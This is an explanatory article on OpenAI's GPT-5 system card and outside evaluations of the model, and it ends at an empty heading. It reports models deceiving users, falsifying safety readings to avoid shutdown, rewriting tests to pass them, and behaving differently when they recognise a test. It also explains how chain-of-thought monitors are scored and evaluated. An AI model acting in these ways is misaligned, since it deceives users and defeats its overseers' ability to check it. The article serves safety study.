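# OpenAI's GPT-5 system card and METR's time-horizon evaluation of GPT-5

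## What are the GPT-5 system card and METR's evaluation?

A system card is a public report in which an AI developer describes the safety tests it ran on a model, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. The card covers OpenAI's own tests and summarizes tests by outside groups. One of these groups, METR, is a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to society. It had three weeks to evaluate whether GPT-5 could do great harm by acting autonomously. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 15 minutes, and judged this ability far from sufficient for the catastrophic risks it examined. METR gave its full reasoning in a separate report, but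 this account relies on the card's summary and METR's other documents.

System cards grew out of model cards, a format from 2019 that gives a model's specifications, intended use and test results. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* that a system card also covers the product around the model, such as the filters that screen its answers. OpenAI's cards have grown from one page each for GPT-2 and GPT-3 to about 60 pages for GPT-5.

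### The models behind the name

GPT-5 is a family of models. In ChatGPT, a router sends each request to one of two main models. The faster model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, while gpt-5-thinking handles harder problems and reasons at length before answering. According to OpenAI, the router's choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools such as web search, and explicit requests like "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on signals from everyday use, including when users switch models. Users who reach their usage limit get a smaller "mini" version of each model.

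Software developers who use GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface (API) bypass the router. They choose one of three model sizes and one of four levels of reasoning effort themselves, according to Willison's *GPT-5* (2025), a guide based on two weeks of early access.

| GPT-5 model | Role | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Fast model for most questions | GPT-4o |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Smaller version of gpt-5-main | GPT-4o-mini |
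| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning model for harder problems | OpenAI o3 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Smaller reasoning model | OpenAI o4-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest reasoning model, for developers | GPT-4.1-nano |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking with extra computation run in parallel | OpenAI o3 Pro |

Most of the card concerns gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, and OpenAI compares each with its predecessor in the table. The two can perform very differently, so it matters which one a claim about "GPT-5" refers to. On the hard portion of HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% and gpt-5-main 25.5%. OpenAI o3 had scored 31.6% and GPT-4o zero. METR's estimate applies only to gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI did not repeat its general safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results a strong proxy, but it did run the biology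 tests on both gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-pro.

A reasoning model such as gpt-5-thinking writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before its answer. OpenAI trains the model to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different approaches and receives rewards for good results. Investigators can examine the chain of thought as well as the answer. They could notice, for example, that a model wrote it was unsure of a fact and then asserted that fact to the user.

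### What OpenAI tested

A large part of the card deals with ordinary use. OpenAI tested whether the models produce content that its policies forbid, whether they resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), and how they handle health questions, foreign languages and social bias. It reported fewer false statements and less deception than in their predecessors. On sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so an improvement on that kind of measure is unsurprising. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy in gpt-5-main also fell, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

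On a set of difficult conversations, gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, and both differences were statistically significant. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the sexual content by hand and judged the violations low in severity.

The card also describes red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. More than 400 outside testers and experts took part. In one exercise, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help planning violent attacks. They compared answers from gpt-5-thinking and OpenAI o3 side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated gpt-5-thinking safer 65% of the time. This percentage does not measure how much practical help the worst answers contained.

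The system card separately covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, found gpt-5-thinking the most resistant of the models it compared, but attackers who could try up to ten times still succeeded in 56.8% of cases. Willison took that figure as a strong signal that the problem remained unsolved.

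### Severe harm and the High level

The remaining tests follow the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The framework has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

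Each category has a High and a Critical level. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before releasing it. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model at the High level could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat and requires safeguards during development. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

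When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers can't tell whether it could have carried it out. OpenAI therefore also uses a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals. For example, when SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, gave gpt-5-thinking multi-step biology tasks, the ordinary model refused every prompt. The helpful-only version attempted them, which let SecureBio compare its scores with those of human experts. OpenAI considers even such scores a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or different tools might bring out more capability.

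METR's evaluation appears in the part of the card on AI self-improvement, but it also covered rogue replication and sandbagging. In rogue replication, an AI system acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of humans. In sandbagging, a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. OpenAI lists close equivalents of both as Research Categories, which are areas that did not yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. Its policy sets no High threshold for these categories against which METR's judgement could be compared.

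### Changes since publication

On 24 April 2026, OpenAI added a section on the chain of thought to the online version of the August 2025 card. The new section reports two sets of tests.

The first set measures monitorability, or how well a second model, the monitor, can work out safety-relevant facts about a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. OpenAI used a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, with 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. In one of the suite's health tests, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) discusses, the monitor has to judge whether a patient's self-diagnosis influenced the model's answer. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate) with the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears (the true negative rate). Its name, g-mean², refers to the square of the geometric mean, which for two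 rates is simply their product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.81. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking was on average more monitorable than OpenAI o3. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. The monitor in these tests was gpt-5-thinking itself, so the results show only what that model could detect. In the GPT-5.5 card, published a day earlier, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped using two of the suite's evaluations internally because of problems with how they graded answers. The GPT-5 card does not specify whether its results include those two.

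The other set of tests measures controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. The test suite, CoT-Control, pairs more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. A low score is desirable because a model that cannot follow such instructions may also be unable to disguise its reasoning from a monitor, although failing to write in lowercase is only indirect evidence of that. OpenAI found low controllability in gpt-5-thinking, similar to that of OpenAI o3.

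These results are relevant to evidence in the original card. OpenAI's count of deceptive answers and METR's search for sandbagging both relied on reading the chain of thought, but in August 2025 the card had no systematic test of how reliable this method was.

The card now gives the red-teaming total as "more than 5,000 hours", but the same sentence was circulating in August 2025 with a figure of more than 9,000. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), also gives 5,000 hours, but in a passage on biological risk, so that figure may refer to a narrower body of work. The card has no note about the figure, and the mismatch alone does not show that OpenAI changed it.

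OpenAI has also published separate documents under the card's name. These include an October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced a later model, GPT-5.2, in December 2025.

### Does the evidence match the claims?

A system card has no fixed template, and a reader may struggle to tell what standard a given test is supposed to meet. Khuu and colleagues, at McMaster University and Université Côte d'Azur, studied this problem in the GPT-5 card. They examined which requirements the card addresses and whether the evidence supports them. They presented the study in 2026 at a Montreal workshop on requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what a system must do before anyone checks whether it does so.

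Two annotators, one versed in AI safety and the other in machine learning, collected the card's claims. They counted as a claim any statement about what the system can or cannot do, or about a threat that OpenAI had mitigated. They then inferred the requirement that each claim seemed to serve, and worked with a third expert in safety-critical systems to settle a final list of 74 claims and 22 requirements. The requirements are the researchers' reconstruction, as the card does not set them out in this form.

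The 74 claims were very unevenly spread across topics. Biological and chemical capabilities had 29, deception had eight, hallucination had four, and multilingual support and fairness had one each. For fairness, OpenAI gave scores on a single bias benchmark, BBQ, without defining "fair". Many claims served several requirements, and the researchers estimated that a change to one claim could affect as many as ten of the 22 requirements.

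Khuu and colleagues then diagrammed the argument on biological and chemical risk, linking each conclusion to the strategy and evidence behind it. Half of the evidence concerned safeguards. The case on chemical risk had much less support than the case on biological risk, resting on one threshold assessment and the safeguards. OpenAI explains in the card that it emphasized biological threats because they are potentially more severe and because tests for them serve as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. The diagram shows how much the argument depends on that choice.

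The counts need careful reading because one strong test may be worth more than ten weak ones, and parts of the reconstruction are open to dispute. One of the 22 requirements is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". This is hard to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger. Another is that the model have little or no biological and chemical capability, although OpenAI's policy allows it to release a highly capable model if the safeguards are adequate. The researchers suggest interviewing the people who write system cards to check such interpretations.

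Khuu and colleagues' finding on emotional dependency is better supported. They found no evidence in the card that could count as fulfilling a requirement in this area. In the card, OpenAI said that it was researching users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT and other forms of distress, and hoped to share more soon. It published measurements in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 27 October. OpenAI had built new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran them on the version of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August, eight days after the launch. Only 50.7% of that model's answers complied with OpenAI's policy in the test of emotional reliance, and 27.3% in the test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. An updated model of 3 October reached 97.6% and 92.6%. The tests were deliberately hard, so the August figures do not represent typical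 conversations, but they show a substantial weakness that the original card had no means of measuring.

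## Does GPT-5 hallucinate and deceive less than earlier models?

In OpenAI's tests, gpt-5-thinking made far fewer false claims than OpenAI o3 and misled users less often. The evidence that gpt-5-main improved on GPT-4o is weaker. It covers only false claims, because OpenAI published deception results only for gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI measures hallucination and deception separately. A hallucination is a false factual claim. In the system card, an answer is deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by reporting a web search that the model never ran. An answer can therefore have either failing without the other.

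### False claims in everyday conversations

OpenAI tested each model on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let it browse the web. Another language model extracted the factual claims from each answer, checked them online and marked minor and major errors. The results are in the system card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
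|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The share of wrong claims was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. The share of answers with a major error fell further, by 78% and 44% respectively. Some of the drop in answers with major errors may be because the answers contain less: gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking made about 6% fewer than o3.

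To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge the extracted claims, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. But disagreement on one claim in four is large compared with error rates of 5% to 13%. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates because the same grader scored all four. If it wrongly marks a fixed share of true claims as false, it adds roughly the same amount to every model's rate, and the real relative gap between models is wider than the measured one.

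### Long answers on public test questions

OpenAI also ran a test on prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact contains questions, written by a language model, that require detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places. FActScore consists of requests for biographies of notable people.

To grade an answer, OpenAI o3 first lists every factual claim in it that is relevant to the question. A separate instance of o3 then takes the claims in batches of ten, runs up to three web searches on each, and marks each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI instructs this second instance not to count a claim as an error if the first instance distorted it. o3 also grades its own answers this way, which could bias the results, but any leniency towards them would make GPT-5's advantage over o3 look smaller.

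The table shows the share of false claims. It combines two charts from OpenAI's system card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Model | Web access | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | No | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
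| OpenAI o3 | No | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-main | No | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

In every column, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. But much of that gain made up for o3's unusually high error rates. Without web access, the older GPT-4o already had error rates close to those of gpt-5-thinking on LongFact, and it had lower error rates than its own successor, gpt-5-main, on two of the three sets.

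OpenAI tested its models on difficult health conversations, using examples that at least two physicians had validated, and found that hallucinations fell eightfold from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, in Human Progress, reports an outside test of scientific citations. Without internet access, GPT-5 fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but still got 39% of them wrong.

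### Short questions and the choice to abstain

The improvement is much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short-answer factual questions that the models answered without web access. The hallucination rate, which here means the share of questions answered wrongly, was 0.40 for gpt-5-thinking and 0.46 for o3. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.55 and 0.54. This hallucination rate is not comparable with the share of false claims in a long answer.

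SimpleQA also has a third outcome, "not attempted", as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains. The card's table omits it, but it follows from the other two:

abstention rate = 1 − accuracy − hallucination rate

gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for its predecessor, o4-mini. These rates come from subtracting the shares of correct and wrong answers from 1 (1 − 0.22 − 0.26 = 0.52 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 1 − 0.24 − 0.75 = 0.01 for o4-mini). When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was wrong more than half the time. The larger gpt-5-thinking declined only 5% of the questions.

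OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published a month after the launch, uses o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini to criticize the usual way of scoring tests. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, at 24% to 22%. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the post, makes two arguments. The first concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an apparently easier task, telling true statements from false ones in an even mix. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task, provided that false statements greatly outnumber true ones and the model's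 probabilities are well calibrated. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen enough examples cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The second argument is about why later training does not remove these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so always guessing is the best strategy. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when p exceeded 50%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because they expect a few extra hallucination tests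 to have little effect while hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

The argument identifies an incentive but doesn't show how much of GPT-5's improvement came from changing it. The incentive has remained strong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the firm's knowledge test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it fails to give the right answer.

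### Training a model to admit failure

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to deceive. If a grader mistakes a confident false report for success, the model earns the same reward as for real success, and training makes such reports more likely. OpenAI o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks when it had not.

To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's web browser or other tools, or made them return errors. A third group lacked essential information, such as the image a user was asking about.

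OpenAI then compared the trained model with o3 on four tests.

| Test | Measure | gpt-5-thinking | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive answers | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive answers | 11% | 61% |
| Chart questions without the chart (CharXiv) | Deceptive answers | 9% | 87% |
| Unanswerable questions (AbstentionBench) | Correct abstentions (higher is better) | 53% | 44% |

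In the coding test, gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of 11 types of obstacle. It improved much less on AbstentionBench, a benchmark from outside OpenAI, where it still tried to answer nearly half of the questions it should have declined to answer.

A slide in OpenAI's launch presentation put GPT-5's coding deception rate at 50% and o3's at 47.4%, but drew GPT-5's bar much shorter. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) noted the mismatch the same day. OpenAI later published a corrected chart that put GPT-5's rate at 16.5%, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. That rate fits both the original bar and the system card's rounded 17%, so the slide probably mislabeled the bar and made GPT-5 look worse than it was.

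### Deception in real conversations

Because tests with planted obstacles cannot show how often a model deceives ordinary users, OpenAI ran an automated monitor over the chain of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), a think-tank commentary, called this the first time a leading developer had explicitly described such monitoring. OpenAI used the monitor to measure deception and did not describe it as a filter that stops deceptive answers from reaching users.

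OpenAI checked the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. It estimated a precision of 81%, meaning that 81% of flagged cases were really deceptive, and a recall of 84%, meaning that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive cases. It is tempting to conclude that 81% of the flags in real traffic were also correct, but precision depends on how common deception is in the set. Let d be the deceptive share of the validation set and f the share of honest cases that the monitor wrongly flags. Then:

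precision = 0.84d / (0.84d + f(1 − d))

At a precision of 0.81, the monitor's false-positive rate f is about 0.197 × d / (1 − d), where d is the deceptive share of the validation set. OpenAI did not publish d, but the monitor flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses in real traffic. If the monitor's error rates were the same there as in validation, f could be no higher than 2.1%, and d no higher than about 10%. If d were 50%, for example, f would be about 20%, and the monitor would have flagged at least 20% of real responses.

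Estimates of the true deception rate depend heavily on that missing number. At the 10% limit, every flag on gpt-5-thinking would be a false alarm, while o3 would still have deceived users in about 3.3% of responses. If 5% of the validation set was deceptive, the true rates would be about 1.3% for gpt-5-thinking and 4.5% for o3. As the false-alarm rate approaches zero, the estimates approach 2.5% and 5.7%. The 2.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often gpt-5-thinking deceives users, but o3's estimated rate is higher in every case.

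This comparison assumes that the monitor detects deception equally well in both models. OpenAI's 2026 finding that gpt-5-thinking is on average more monitorable than o3 partly supports this assumption. The totals also mix minor deception with more serious kinds. When OpenAI sorted the flags by type, gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources despite instructions to do so. In many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite, so "deception" may be too strong a word.

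### Apollo Research's attempts to provoke deception

OpenAI brought in Apollo Research, an outside group, to test for deception using scenarios that give a model a reason to act covertly. Apollo ran 26 evaluations with more than 4,600 samples. The system card reports that gpt-5-thinking acted deceptively in about 4% of runs and o3 in 8%. The helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking did so in 28%, which suggests that the ordinary model's low rate depends on its safety training. Because the scenarios are built to elicit deception, these percentages don't estimate how often it happens in normal use.

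Apollo Research's later post, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, lowered the two main figures to 2.46% and 5.12%. Apollo had adopted a stricter definition of deception in one coding environment, where the measured rate dropped from 57% to 2.1%. The ratio between the models barely changed, but the earlier definition in that one environment had accounted for a large part of the original total.

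gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one test. In this test, a model takes safety measurements and reports them to an auditor, knowing that bad readings could lead regulators to shut the organization down. When given an ordinary goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, gpt-5-thinking reported false values in 3% of runs. When the instructions made the goal its only measure of success, it reported false values in 21% of runs, compared with 1% for o3. In one run, it invented a "backup refrigerator" to justify a false temperature.

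Apollo also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In the card, Apollo reported that gpt-5-thinking was less likely to mention being tested in runs where it acted covertly, and took this as partial evidence that the model adjusted its behaviour when it suspected a test. METR reviewed the model's reasoning traces and also saw it reason about being tested.

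Apollo later withdrew its interpretation of the pattern. With improved grading, it found that gpt-5-thinking reasoned about how a task would be graded in 48% of samples, and recognized a test of its alignment (its honesty or ethics) in 14%. Across all samples, the model was still slightly less deceptive when it recognized such a test (a correlation of −0.051). But rates of recognition and deception both varied widely between scenarios, which can produce a correlation in the pooled data even if recognizing a test has no effect on behaviour. Within individual scenarios, Apollo generally found no significant relationship. In the one exception, the model was more likely to act covertly when it recognized the test. Apollo no longer regards the correlation as clear evidence that recognizing a test causes good behaviour, but says it cannot rule out that the model behaves better in its tests than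 in real use.

### Does the improvement extend beyond the training cases?

OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible coding tasks, broken tools and missing inputs, and most of OpenAI's own deception tests use the same kinds of case. The model may have learned to admit failure in those situations without becoming more honest in others.

The results support a weaker version of this objection. Deception fell by 64% to 90% relative to o3 in the three tests that most resemble the training. Flags for deception in real conversations fell by 56%, and deception in Apollo's scenarios fell by about half. On AbstentionBench, the share of missed abstentions fell by only 16%. These measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gains are generally smaller on tests less like the training cases. Real conversations are an imperfect check because, like the training cases, they include broken tools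 and missing attachments. Apollo's scenarios differ more from the training, and deception fell there on average, but the result on falsified measurements was worse.

Results from an outside coding test are more mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automated tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. The models were told to follow the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests or adding code that recognized them. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, need not involve lying to the user. On one set of realistic software tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3 49%. When the models could stop and flag the problem for a human, the rates fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3.

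The prompt also had a large effect on cheating. On a set of simpler programming problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of tasks under one loosely worded prompt. Under a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed tests, it cheated in 1%, compared with 33% for o3. Training on impossible tasks may have made GPT-5 more likely to report a problem when it has a clear way to do so. On the realistic software tasks, however, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time despite a similar strict prompt.

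OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past user conversations with a new model before release. The wider study covered about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI notes that traditional tests, which target known problems, tend to favour situations in which a problem has already occurred, and that models often recognize them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified almost all of the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones. The study also found a new form of deception in GPT-5.1, which used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. OpenAI concluded that replaying conversations would have exposed this before GPT-5.1's release.

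## How did OpenAI judge the risk of severe harm?

OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry, and judged it below High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In biology, the model performed about as well as OpenAI o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025 without a High rating. The new rating was a precaution, but it meant that OpenAI now relied on safeguards to justify release in biology, rather than on the model being too weak to help an attacker.

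### Biology and chemistry: High as a precaution

Although OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that gpt-5-thinking met the High threshold, it thought the model was close. It rated the model High mainly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable. In July 2025 it had made the same choice for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI argued then that a series of small gains could take its models past the threshold.

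The biology tests focused on tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up in the laboratory and rarely write down. The results were mixed.

| Test | Task | Comparison with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions about laboratory problems, with several options to select | All models beat the median expert (22.1%) |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions about errors in published procedures, with no options given | All models fell below the median expert (42%) |
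| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions about obscure practical details | All models beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus (80%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions about errors in unpublished procedures | gpt-5-thinking came first, one point ahead of o3 |

The virology result does little to separate dangerous models from safe ones, because even the older GPT-4o beat the average human score on an easier version of the same test. ProtocolQA tests something closer to what a novice would need, because the model has to work out the solution instead of recognizing it in a list. The lead on TroubleshootingBench is one or two questions.

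gpt-5-thinking also scored close to o3 on SecureBio's tests. On the virology test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 42.0%, while human experts averaged 22.6% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. On a test of rare specialist knowledge, gpt-5-thinking scored 47.6% and o3 44.1%. The helpful-only versions of the two models also scored about the same on multi-step tasks. On programming a laboratory robot, the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15, below both o3 and the human baseline at 0.22.

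These similarities suggest that if gpt-5-thinking was close enough to the threshold to need High safeguards, o3 may have needed them too. *ChatGPT Agent*, a July 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, made this argument about o3 before GPT-5 came out. It pointed out that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI had never explained why this did not amount to meaningful help for novices.

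### Did OpenAI find the model's full biological ability?

Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of weaker models with open weights. Anyone can download such models and train them further, so before the release OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss itself to try to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes this work.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI had not likewise trained a version of GPT-5 for maximum biological ability. OpenAI already had the data and used the same biology tests on both models. Adler suggested that this omission might be one reason OpenAI lacked definitive evidence.

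SecureBio's figures lend the objection some support, because they show that a helpful-only model's score can fall well short of what a model knows. OpenAI relied mainly on the helpful-only model to reveal hidden ability, but removing refusals does not add knowledge of biology. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, the helpful-only version scored 42.9% and the ordinary version scored 53.7%. Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so they do not explain the gap. o3 showed a similar drop.

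The objection is a weaker argument against releasing GPT-5, because OpenAI kept the weights private and had already adopted the safeguards for a High rating. Ordinary users could not retrain the model as they could gpt-oss. Still, testing a fine-tuned version would have shown how close GPT-5 was to the threshold and what a thief could do with stolen weights.

OpenAI's choice of which setting to test is also disputed. A test of maximum ability should arguably use the strongest setting, gpt-5-thinking-pro, which uses extra computation, but OpenAI used gpt-5-thinking as a proxy in most tests. It made an exception for biology because the extra computation can raise scores and the model was already near the High threshold. The card has no results for pro in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. This matters less for the hacking tests, which already gave the model credit if any of 12 attempts succeeded.

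It is also unclear what result would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. None fully described how the developer had tried to bring out the model's best performance, or specified what evidence would prove the developer's conclusions wrong. The GPT-5 card doesn't specify such evidence either. OpenAI gives an "indicative threshold" of 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench, but does not explain which combination of scores would count as definitive evidence.

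### Cybersecurity: below High

Under OpenAI's policy, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking on capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a program or system. Across more than 100 of these challenges, gpt-5-thinking did no better than earlier models. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must plan and carry out a complete attack. OpenAI built five such scenarios, four of light difficulty and one of medium, and ran each 30 times. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of them. With a rough plan to follow, it occasionally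 solved two of the light ones.

The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking. It solved one light scenario twice without hints, and with hints it became the first model to solve the medium scenario. OpenAI thinks this is probably because gpt-5-thinking typically works for a shorter time on each attempt. If so, gpt-5-thinking scored zero partly because it stopped trying sooner, and it might score higher in a setup that made it continue.

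The main measure, pass@12, is the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. With c successes in 30 runs, the usual estimate is:

pass@12 = 1 − C(30 − c, 12) / C(30, 12)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. One success gives a score of 40% and two give 65%, so a single lucky run can change the score a lot.

OpenAI acknowledges that its confidence intervals can be too narrow. It calculates them by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, which ignores how much the result depends on which problems were chosen. The method is also unreliable when pass rates are near 0% or 100%. If all 30 attempts at a scenario fail, every resample contains only failures, so the interval has zero width. But a model with a 9% success rate would fail all 30 attempts about 6% of the time.

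Pattern Labs, an outside security company, found more progress than OpenAI did. gpt-5-thinking solved 17 of the company's 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It solved several that o3 had failed. Pattern Labs still concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and that it met neither of the conditions in OpenAI's definition of High. The results show a clear limit to the model's ability, but four hard challenges are too few to locate that limit precisely.

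### AI self-improvement: below High

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI ran six tests of software engineering and machine-learning research and reported modest improvement across them.

The most demanding test used 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model had to diagnose the cause from the code and experiment records. gpt-5-thinking got the highest score of any model tested, but it solved only 2% of the problems on average. It did far better on well-defined work. OpenAI's launch announcement reported a score of 74.9% on a benchmark of known software bugs.

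The 2% result is good evidence that GPT-5 could not replace an experienced researcher on hard problems, but weaker evidence about the High threshold, because an assistant can be valuable without solving problems that take a whole team more than a day. METR separately thought it unlikely that the model would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, which is a much higher bar than the High threshold.

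EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are both rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and that Astra is also rated High in AI self-improvement.

### How the biological safeguards work

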